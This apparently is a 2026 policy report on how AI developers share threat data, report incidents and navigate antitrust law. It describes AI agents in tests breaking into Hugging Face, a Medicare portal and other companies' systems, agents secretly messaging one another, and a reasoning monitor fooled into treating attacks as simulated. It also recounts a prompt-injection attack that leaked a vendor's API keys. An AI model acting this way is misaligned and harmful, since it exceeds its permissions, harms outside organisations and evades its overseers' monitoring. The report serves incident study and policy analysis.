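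Data pooled among developers is more useful when attackers steal credentials. A Russian-speaking criminal group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system that made it reveal the vendor's API keys. These keys, which give software access to a model, came from several AI providers. The group used them to continue its attacks at the vendor's expense, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It sought access to an unreleased Claude model but did not get it.

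This activity would seem to any single provider to come from a legitimate customer. If two providers noticed unusual activity on the same vendor's keys at the same time, they could infer that someone had broken into the vendor and cancel the keys before the group did more damage. They would need to compare customer names and internet addresses quickly, because a public report months later would come too late.

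Pooled data might also reveal links between cases that each company has already published. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese campaign to harass the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li. In September, Anthropic described accounts linked to Chinese security agencies that monitored the same dissident's X account. The two companies may have seen different parts of one program, or the work of two agencies with a common target. Comparing their account records might settle the question, which the published reports leave open.

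### Criticisms and replies

The companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Its report goes beyond America's rivals to cover Emirati officials, a French advertising agency and a surveillance company that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean, but readers cannot tell what Anthropic left out.

A report's subject can serve its publisher's interests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described ChatGPT accounts of likely Chinese origin that produced posts against new American data centers, which OpenAI needs for its business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's report echoed what others in the technology industry had been saying. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) reported that the campaigns did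 not seem to have been effective, but that they showed how pro-China operators were testing AI tools.

Anticipating criticism, OpenAI said it published the findings to help others spot covert attempts to manipulate a legitimate debate. The findings may well be accurate, but they could still help OpenAI by making genuine local opponents of data centers look suspect.

Threat reports can also be advertising. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the November findings alongside a Gemini-based security product, and readers can request a demonstration of another on the full report's page. Anthropic emphasizes that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse it describes involved its Fable or Mythos models. This reassures customers, but Fable had been on general sale for only about two months of the period covered. However, a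 company that wanted only good publicity would probably not describe how its safeguards failed against Chinese police or how its model helped build a national surveillance system.

Outsiders can't easily check attribution because the main evidence is in private conversations. AI CERTs noted that some researchers urged caution about the November 2025 case because it had little independent validation. The companies can't always verify what users tell their models either. OpenAI estimated the size of a Cambodian romance scam largely from the scammers' own messages and warned that it could not confirm their figures.

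The strongest attributions have support from outside the company. All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed the identities of people in the Central African network. Anthropic also matched some of Claude's text word for word with posts by Russian state media. The match proves where the text ended up but is weaker evidence of who ordered it.

Delay is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to act on the reports. OpenAI published its account of a distillation campaign almost three months after the first known activity. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes false claims about Moldova's president that circulated before an election in September 2025. Anthropic shut down the operations in that report no earlier than December 2025, so even prompt publication would probably have come too late for Moldovan voters.

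Waiting to publish can be sensible. Anthropic was still tracing wider networks behind some of the Chinese accounts when the September report came out, and an early announcement could have alerted the people it was looking for. Warning other developers confidentially avoids much of this risk, and the companies say they do this. They could make that claim easier to check by publishing the date they banned the accounts and the date they first told another company in each case.

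## Reporting incidents so that others can learn from them

Developers have published fuller dates for cases where their own AI agents caused the damage. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Within two months, Anthropic, UK AISI, Meta and Google had acknowledged that models being tested had attacked real people or organizations.

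### Near misses and precursor events

The chance that others will hear of an AI mishap depends on whether it caused harm, or how close it came. People often call any mishap an incident, but in a full incident, the system causes harm. In a near miss, luck or a last safeguard prevents the harm. In a precursor event, a control fails or a model does something it shouldn't be able to do, but nobody is in danger yet.

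OpenAI's agents went through all of these stages. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the first signs to May, when agents that should have been working separately began leaving each other messages on an internal software server. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents' activity in the network, but on-call staff let the test continue. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server. They fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and testing resumed on July 7. For Hugging Face, this episode was a near miss, but between July 11 and 13, agents compromised parts of its systems.

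Near misses and precursors are especially useful for learning because they are more common than disasters and happen while there is still time to act. They are also the least likely to become known outside the company. No outsider has been harmed, so nobody complains. The event usually falls below any legal threshold for reporting, and reporting it means admitting to a weakness that may never cause harm.

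Sometimes the developer itself doesn't recognize the warning. One OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July 5 response did not grasp their significance. Because its own teams had not put the signs together, OpenAI could hardly have warned Anthropic about them. The company concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signs should have led to an earlier response. For its most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

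OpenAI reported an ordinary software flaw much more quickly. On July 6 it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about a vulnerability that the agents had used. Security teams know to report such a flaw to the software's maker. It was less obvious whom to tell that agents had started cooperating without permission. That behavior, like deception, fits poorly into the Frontier Model Forum's categories for sharing information.

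### Who learned what, and when

All dates in the table are from 2026. A developer may have told a government without announcing it, because official reports can be confidential.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the affected organization learned | When a government learned | When rivals and the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Found the intrusion itself by July 16; heard from OpenAI on July 20 | Not known | July 16 (the intrusion); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
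| Three incidents with Anthropic models | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | Not known | July 30 |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | By September | Not known | September |
| UK AISI's tests, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | July 25–28 | By August 4 | Not known | The tester is a government body | August 4 |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 enters a company's systems | Not known | Apparently late July | Not known | Not known | August 5 |
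| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July | Date not known | Not known | September 18 |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Emailed September 10, read September 11 | Prime minister's office informed nine days after the email | By September 24 |

Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent when it announced the break-in, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Because Hugging Face might soon have identified OpenAI without help, OpenAI's prompt admission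 is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if nobody else were investigating.

According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first two organizations Anthropic reached had not detected the activity. Anthropic told them within three days of finding it.

Reporting was slower in the Medicare case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released to Australia's parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12 but waited about four weeks to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI sent the email to an address meant for security tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the following afternoon. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health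 department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach.

In several cases, the longest delay came before the developer knew about the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its January incident, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record the Medicare breach. Faster reporting would not have shortened either delay, because someone first had to look through the records.

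### One disclosure leads to others

OpenAI's disclosure led at least one competitor to check its own test runs. Anthropic says it began its review in response on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. It then urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

All three incidents involved tests run with Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates several developers' models. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson said that the firm notified all the relevant developers in late July and that the Gemini incidents involved the same security issues. The dates suggest a chain from OpenAI to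 Anthropic to Irregular, and then to Google and Meta, but nobody has confirmed that Anthropic's notice prompted Irregular's warnings to the others.

Irregular's tests show why near misses matter. They had gone wrong with an Anthropic model in January and again in April, before Gemini broke into three companies in May. If anyone had noticed the January breach and told Irregular's other clients, those clients could have checked their connections before the later tests. But nobody had noticed it, so a better sharing agreement alone would not have helped.

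After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also searched its records of billions of training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare case. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later searched its sites for OpenAI agents and found unauthorized edits, heavy traffic and failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such cases. Both rival developers and organizations that might have been victims could therefore use the disclosures.

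But a public warning did not make everyone stop. UK AISI's incidents began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement, and its agents took unsanctioned action in 19 of 122 attempts. The institute may not have seen OpenAI's experience as relevant to its own tests, because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access.

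Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which the company came across only in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most suspicious. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Another developer could avoid this mistake by not limiting its search to tests it already believes were connected to the internet.

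Anthropic also built new safety tests, partly inspired by OpenAI's incident and other companies' disclosures. In a re-creation of one of Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic published the transcript of that incident so others could study it.

OpenAI now relies heavily on software that reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and calculated that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic found that a similar monitor of its own would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Newer live monitors caught the incident reliably. Anthropic's finding could matter a great deal to OpenAI, which can test its own system for the same weakness.

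Independent investigators can add details that a company might leave out. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own report on OpenAI's incident on the same day that OpenAI published its report. Anthropic has agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and hear confidential information from employees. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

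### The legal duties

Developers made these disclosures under laws that required relatively little reporting. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already impose reporting duties, and New York's RAISE Act is due to impose them from January 1, 2027.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
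| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Largely California's definition | A "serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
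| Do other developers see the report? | No, only an anonymized annual summary | Not routinely; the office is to issue annual reports | No duty to pass it on |

California's definition covers four kinds of event. The first two are loss of control over a model and tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

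The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit this definition. It caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls in a test of hacking rather than deception, but lawyers could dispute whether they deceived anyone and whether the catastrophic risk had materially increased. Google's three break-ins, which Gemini abandoned after identifying the companies as real, seem even further from the threshold. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. An early sign like the May messages could appear in those summaries, but only if the developer had recognized its importance.

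New York's legislature came closer to covering near misses in a bill it passed in June 2025. The bill would have applied when a model acted without a user's request or when controls failed critically, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that made it much more like California's law.

The EU's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights. The voluntary Code of Practice sets more precise deadlines, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but remained subject to the Act. The five-day rule appears to fit the Hugging Face case better than anything in California's law. But the Act governs models on the European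 market, and it is less clear whether it covers an internal research model like the one that caused most of the damage.

These deadlines generally start when a developer discovers or confirms an incident, so a company that searches its old test records thoroughly may create legal duties that it would avoid by not looking. Requiring companies to review high-risk tests within a fixed period would remove this advantage of not looking, though the reviews would take staff time and computing.

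In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and asked for a legislative proposal to override many of them. An executive order can't cancel a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's SB 53 lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict.

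The law did not require California to publish any figures in 2026. The state's annual summaries begin in January 2027 and will combine information from different companies. They can show how common reported incidents are, but an engineer at Google could not use a count alone to fix anything.

### Does a duty to report discourage sharing?

The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that sharing information might itself trigger a duty to report, and it also has practical objections to broad mandates. It warns that overly broad definitions would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret vague definitions differently, making their reports hard to compare. It also argues that short deadlines lead to unreliable reports if they are set as though the developer has already found the cause.

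Anthropic's experience supports the point about deadlines. On July 30, a week after its search began, the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that interpretation, and it now thinks that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Still, the early account gave other developers a reason to check their test environments while the analysis continued. The EU's Code allows for this through a first report, followed by updates and a final report.

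Developers also have reason to fear the consequences of admitting an incident. Two days after Meta confirmed its incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Mark Zuckerberg questioning the company's safeguards and governance. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the same week it published its technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and other states asked the company to preserve documents. Opponents in a lawsuit may also use a report as evidence. But the letter, the subpoena and the requests to preserve documents followed public disclosures, and a confidential report to a state office might have exposed the companies to less of this pressure. Fear of punishment is therefore partly an argument for protecting reports, whether voluntary or mandatory.

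The best reply to the FMF is that voluntary disclosure misses embarrassing incidents, as several examples from the summer show. According to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta confirmed its incident on the same day The Information reported it, based on accounts from people familiar with the matter. Google had known of its incidents since late July but kept quiet about them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, in May and had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis.

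Google's decision shows that a voluntary system can fail even when a company has a defensible reason for not disclosing an incident. Google did not think the hacks required public disclosure because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had stopped each intrusion once it recognized a real target. By that reasoning, a developer would never publish a near miss. Irregular had already told the other affected developers about the common fault, so Google's silence probably did not leave them exposed. But they did not learn that Gemini had stopped on its own. Claude Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing that its target was real, and comparing the two cases might have helped explain why the models behaved differently.

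Voluntary disclosure improved under public attention. On September 16 OpenAI published six more reports of concerning behavior and introduced a new process for raising safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what it will report and when. Neither company has yet shown that it will continue these disclosures when the news coverage fades.

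SB 53 was in force all summer, and OpenAI and Anthropic still published far more than it appears to have required. That is only weak evidence against the FMF's position, because SB 53 is narrow and companies might respond differently to a broad law. A workable compromise would require reports of clearly defined serious events and protect confidential reports of near misses, as aviation does. A developer could then describe a failed control without starting an enforcement case, but would have to report a break-in at another company.

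A law can also specify who should receive a report. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the news took nine days to reach Australia's AI Safety Institute, which was better placed to judge what the agent's behavior meant.

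## Antitrust law and cooperation on safety

Antitrust law can't explain why Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins, because a developer doesn't need an agreement with a rival to publish its own findings. The law matters when developers want to act together, and they often cite it as a reason for not cooperating more. They argue that antitrust law applies to agreements between competitors and nothing clearly exempts agreements about AI safety, so company lawyers block them, including some that would have reduced risk. The legal part of this argument is strong for some kinds of cooperation and weak for others. There is less evidence for the claims about what lawyers block and what difference it makes.

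### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute since 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, but these needn't be written, and a court can infer one from how companies behave. So a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate Section 1.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts mostly judge agreements by one of two standards. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. Price-fixing and dividing up a market are the usual examples. Agreements to limit output are generally illegal per se too, because shortages also raise prices.

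Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for example by producing a better product. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their damages, and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that a federal decision not to sue doesn't bind state attorneys general. Because of these risks, and because litigation could take years, a company's lawyers may advise against a plan that would probably survive in court.

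Exchanging information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on output. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court declined to treat even exchanges of price data as illegal per se, because they are not always harmful. Courts look at the structure of the market and the kind of information exchanged. They worry most when a few companies dominate the market and the information is recent, secret and specific to one company, especially if it concerns prices or plans.

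Frontier AI has few sellers, and useful safety information is often recent, secret and specific. These features can raise antitrust concerns, but the information usually concerns a flaw or an attacker. If Anthropic tells OpenAI the wording of a jailbreak, OpenAI learns nothing that would help the two companies charge more, so the exchange is hard to attack under the rule of reason. If Anthropic adds that the repair will delay its next model until March, OpenAI learns that it has less reason to hurry with its own, and a plaintiff could argue that the exchange reduced competition.

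### Why safety is a weak defense

Companies can't count on a court to excuse a restriction on competition on the grounds that the restriction makes people safer. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competitive bidding, and argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

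The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition in its industry is too dangerous. If developers agreed to delay their models and defended the agreement by saying that racing makes them careless, they would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

The decision is less of a problem for developers that exchange jailbreaks. They can argue that the exchange makes each developer's product more secure, which customers want, and that they still compete on everything else. This is an ordinary benefit to competition. Safety is a weak defense for an agreement to compete less, but companies need that defense only if they have made such an agreement.

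AI developers might persuade a court to distinguish the engineers' case. Felstead suggests that judges could be more lenient with a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. Courts have also sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to unusual agreements. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which Felstead quotes for the rule against limiting output, the Court applied the rule of reason because college sports can't exist without some agreement among the teams, though it still struck down the NCAA's restriction.

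### Europe and Britain

An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where most of them also sell. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements and looser coordination that restrict competition, and Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar rule. Under both, companies can defend an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. This gives safety research a clearer defence than American law does, but fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for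 the cleaning fluid. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably share a testing tool but not agree to stop at a minimum level of safety.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The following ranking applies the American rules to four things that developers might do together.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a jailbreak | Low | The information concerns a flaw, and each company decides how to respond | Revealing launch plans, or agreeing to ban the same customers |
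| Sharing test methods | Low to moderate | Better tests improve products, but a common test can become a barrier | Designing a standard that smaller rivals can't meet |
| Jointly delaying a release | High | Competitors agree to keep products from customers | Leaving the danger or the end date vague |
| A coordinated pause | Highest | Competitors agree to stop developing a whole class of models | Binding promises and penalties for leaving |

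Sharing test methods carries more antitrust risk than sharing jailbreaks because a shared test can become a requirement. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The plastic conduit's maker sued and won. A similar dispute could arise in AI if the largest developers wrote a standard requiring a very expensive test, then persuaded customers to buy only models that had passed it.

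Developers might want to delay a release for reasons that benefit the public. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to give the government more than 30 days with an unreleased model. A company that did this alone would lose time to its rivals, so each might agree only if the others did. However, a court could treat an agreement to keep products off the market for longer as a limit on output.

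### The coordinated pause

In a coordinated pause, developers agree to stop certain work until they have dealt with a danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed version, which Felstead describes. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others. The others then stop work on similar models while the danger is investigated and reduced. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

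The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to pausing. If each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A contract to pause together could be illegal per se. Felstead also considers an arrangement in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. He finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

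Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause in AI development would need clear rules for starting and ending it, and would have to include several leading developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. These features make a pause more likely to work, but they are also good evidence of an agreement among competitors. A vague promise to be careful would carry less antitrust risk but be much less useful.

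A lawsuit may soon test how little it takes to form an agreement under antitrust law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publicly responded favorably the same day. On September 18, four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country, who they say would get less for their money.

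The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement called on government to support a global effort, and companies are generally free to ask for regulation together. The plaintiffs accept this, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. The case therefore depends on whether four executives who praised the same idea in public had agreed to carry it out. Courts usually require more than similar behavior by rivals to find an agreement. Even if the companies win, the lawsuit has given their lawyers a reason to worry about public statements.

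Legislation could remove the antitrust problem. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop at defined capability thresholds, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. He considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a follow-up to his September essay, proposes principles for AI legislation.

### Project Glasswing

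Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos, is a different case because one company restricted access to its own product. Its launch partners in April 2026 were mostly large technology companies, along with one bank (JPMorganChase) and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access.

The program is still open to an antitrust objection. A small security company outside the program had to compete with firms that could already use the best available tool for finding flaws, and its customers stayed exposed for longer. If every powerful model were released this way, the largest firms would repeatedly get a head start, and Anthropic would have a say in which firms those were.

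Under American law, this objection is weak as long as Anthropic alone chooses its partners. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement to restrain trade, and a company can normally decide whom to sell to unless it is protecting a monopoly. A monopoly would be hard to prove because OpenAI and Google sell rival models. The objection would be stronger if the partners voted on which of their competitors could join, because that would resemble a boycott.

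Developers would also face more antitrust risk if they restricted access to their models together. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has been studying whether limited releases like Glasswing could slow Chinese distillation. Just Security notes that this might require coordination, since a copier needs access to only one of several comparable models. A joint decision by OpenAI and Anthropic to serve only trusted partners would be much riskier than Anthropic's decision to do so alone, even if both companies chose the same partners for the same good reasons. Informal encouragement from officials would not necessarily protect them. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in 1940, when oil companies argued that the government had known of their scheme to support prices.

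### Do company lawyers block cooperation?

Several people in a position to know say antitrust concerns discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety. The executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) told Congress that these concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter distillation. Employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust fears in off-the-record meetings, according to Just Security. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor (a rule that protects specified conduct from liability), cautious legal teams would allow hardly any contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

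Antitrust concerns may discourage quick, informal contact the most. A researcher who finds a jailbreak may want to call someone at another company the same day, but may not bother if the call needs legal review. A startup without antitrust lawyers has even more reason to avoid the call.

The distillation case suggests that the fear of antitrust liability is real. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all lose money when a rival copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to fight copying together. If they still avoided discussing countermeasures, reluctance to help one another is unlikely to be the reason.

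For simpler kinds of sharing, antitrust looks more like an excuse. The same companies have exchanged jailbreaks through the FMF since 2025, tested one another's models and written a common scale for rating jailbreaks. Their lawyers evidently approved all of this under existing law. When Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to start work. Both companies face the same law, so they disagree partly about how much risk to accept.

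There is no public list of projects that lawyers have stopped. Accounts of such cases come mainly from people who want the law changed, and a company's lawyer may cite antitrust when the company has other reasons to refuse. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Miller is an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, so at least some specialists would give more permissive advice than company researchers report hearing.

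It is harder to establish whether the blocked cooperation would have reduced risk. A faster warning about a jailbreak that works on several models would almost certainly help, if the recipients acted on it. Joint action against distillation might delay the spread of dangerous abilities, though copiers have evaded companies' separate efforts for years. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but Anthropic itself warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Antitrust is also not the only reason pauses don't happen. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop large training runs for six months, and none did, although each could have stopped alone without any antitrust risk.

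### Existing ways to reduce the legal risk

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, issued guidelines in 2000 on collaborations among competitors. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyze a joint project and set out "safety zones" for projects they would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024.

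Withdrawing the guidelines probably reduced companies' confidence more than their legal protection. The main safety zone covered collaborations whose members had no more than 20% of the market, and the FMF's six members must have far more than that. But the guidelines had reassured companies that regulators saw value in cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against withdrawing them.

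In 2026 the agencies opened a joint public inquiry into replacing the guidelines. Just Security reported that RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Mercatus Center's Alden Abbott were among those who asked the agencies for advice on AI security. The agencies do not appear to have issued any since. Antitrust experts were still calling for it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on November 17, 2026.

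The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection for joint research. Courts must judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. Just Security is more doubtful, because formal contracts are a poor fit for fast-moving research. Both can be right, since a contract is practical for a year-long program to develop tests but not for a quick phone call. The statute excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover an agreement to pause AI development.

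A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, and a favorable response does not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing. The delay is partly the agencies' choice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they promised to answer requests about the emergency within seven days of receiving the necessary information. No frontier developer appears to have announced a request for a letter on safety cooperation, which is surprising if antitrust is the main obstacle to it.

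The closest precedent is from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies acknowledged that lawyers were advising companies not to share cyber threat information with competitors, and issued a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". A similar statement on jailbreaks and other AI threats would not need a vote in Congress, but like a business review letter, it would leave companies open to private and state lawsuits. Congress passed a statute on cyber threats 20 months after the 2014 statement.

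Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that a state government can authorize AI companies to coordinate on safety despite federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but the state must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise the private companies that carry it out. California, for example, would need officials who understood each agreement well enough to reject a bad one, because announcing that developers may agree among themselves would not be enough.

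### The 2015 cybersecurity act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies much broader protection than an antitrust exemption. It covers the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a software flaw or signs of an attack, and "defensive measures" against such threats.

| Protection | Effect |
|---|---|
| Permission to share | Companies may share covered information for cybersecurity purposes despite other laws |
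| Antitrust | Sharing covered information, or helping another company deal with a threat, is not an antitrust violation |
| Lawsuits | Courts must dismiss claims over monitoring or sharing that followed the act's rules |
| Public records | The government cannot release what companies share under freedom of information laws |
| Secrets | Sharing with the government does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection |
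| Regulation | Agencies generally cannot use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities |

In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat, and protect the information they receive against unauthorized access.

The act already covers some information about AI, such as stolen passwords for an AI service or an attack that makes an AI agent reveal a customer's files, because these are ordinary cyber threats. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it also covers certain safety research. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon fits less well, because the act's definitions mainly concern breaking into computer systems or damaging their data, and the jailbreak defeats a safeguard without doing either. A model that deceives its developer fits even less well. In a summary, Senator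 Schiff's office (2026) slightly exaggerates when it says that no equivalent protection exists for sharing information about AI threats.

Congress has also been renewing the act for only short periods, which makes it hard for companies to build a permanent sharing program on its protection. In February 2026 Congress extended the act only to the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Information that companies share after that date will be protected only if Congress renews the act again, but information shared earlier will stay protected. A draft House bill on AI from June would extend the act through fiscal 2035. ArcaMax reported that political objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal.

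### The bill of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to fill the gap for AI. The bill, which has a companion in the House, lists six risks. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the bill.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
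| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A distillation campaign aimed at a model's hacking skills |
| AI substantially helps with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | A jailbreak that unlocks laboratory advice on a virus |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health or safety | An agent that can shut down part of a power grid |
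| AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down | A model that learns to evade its monitors |
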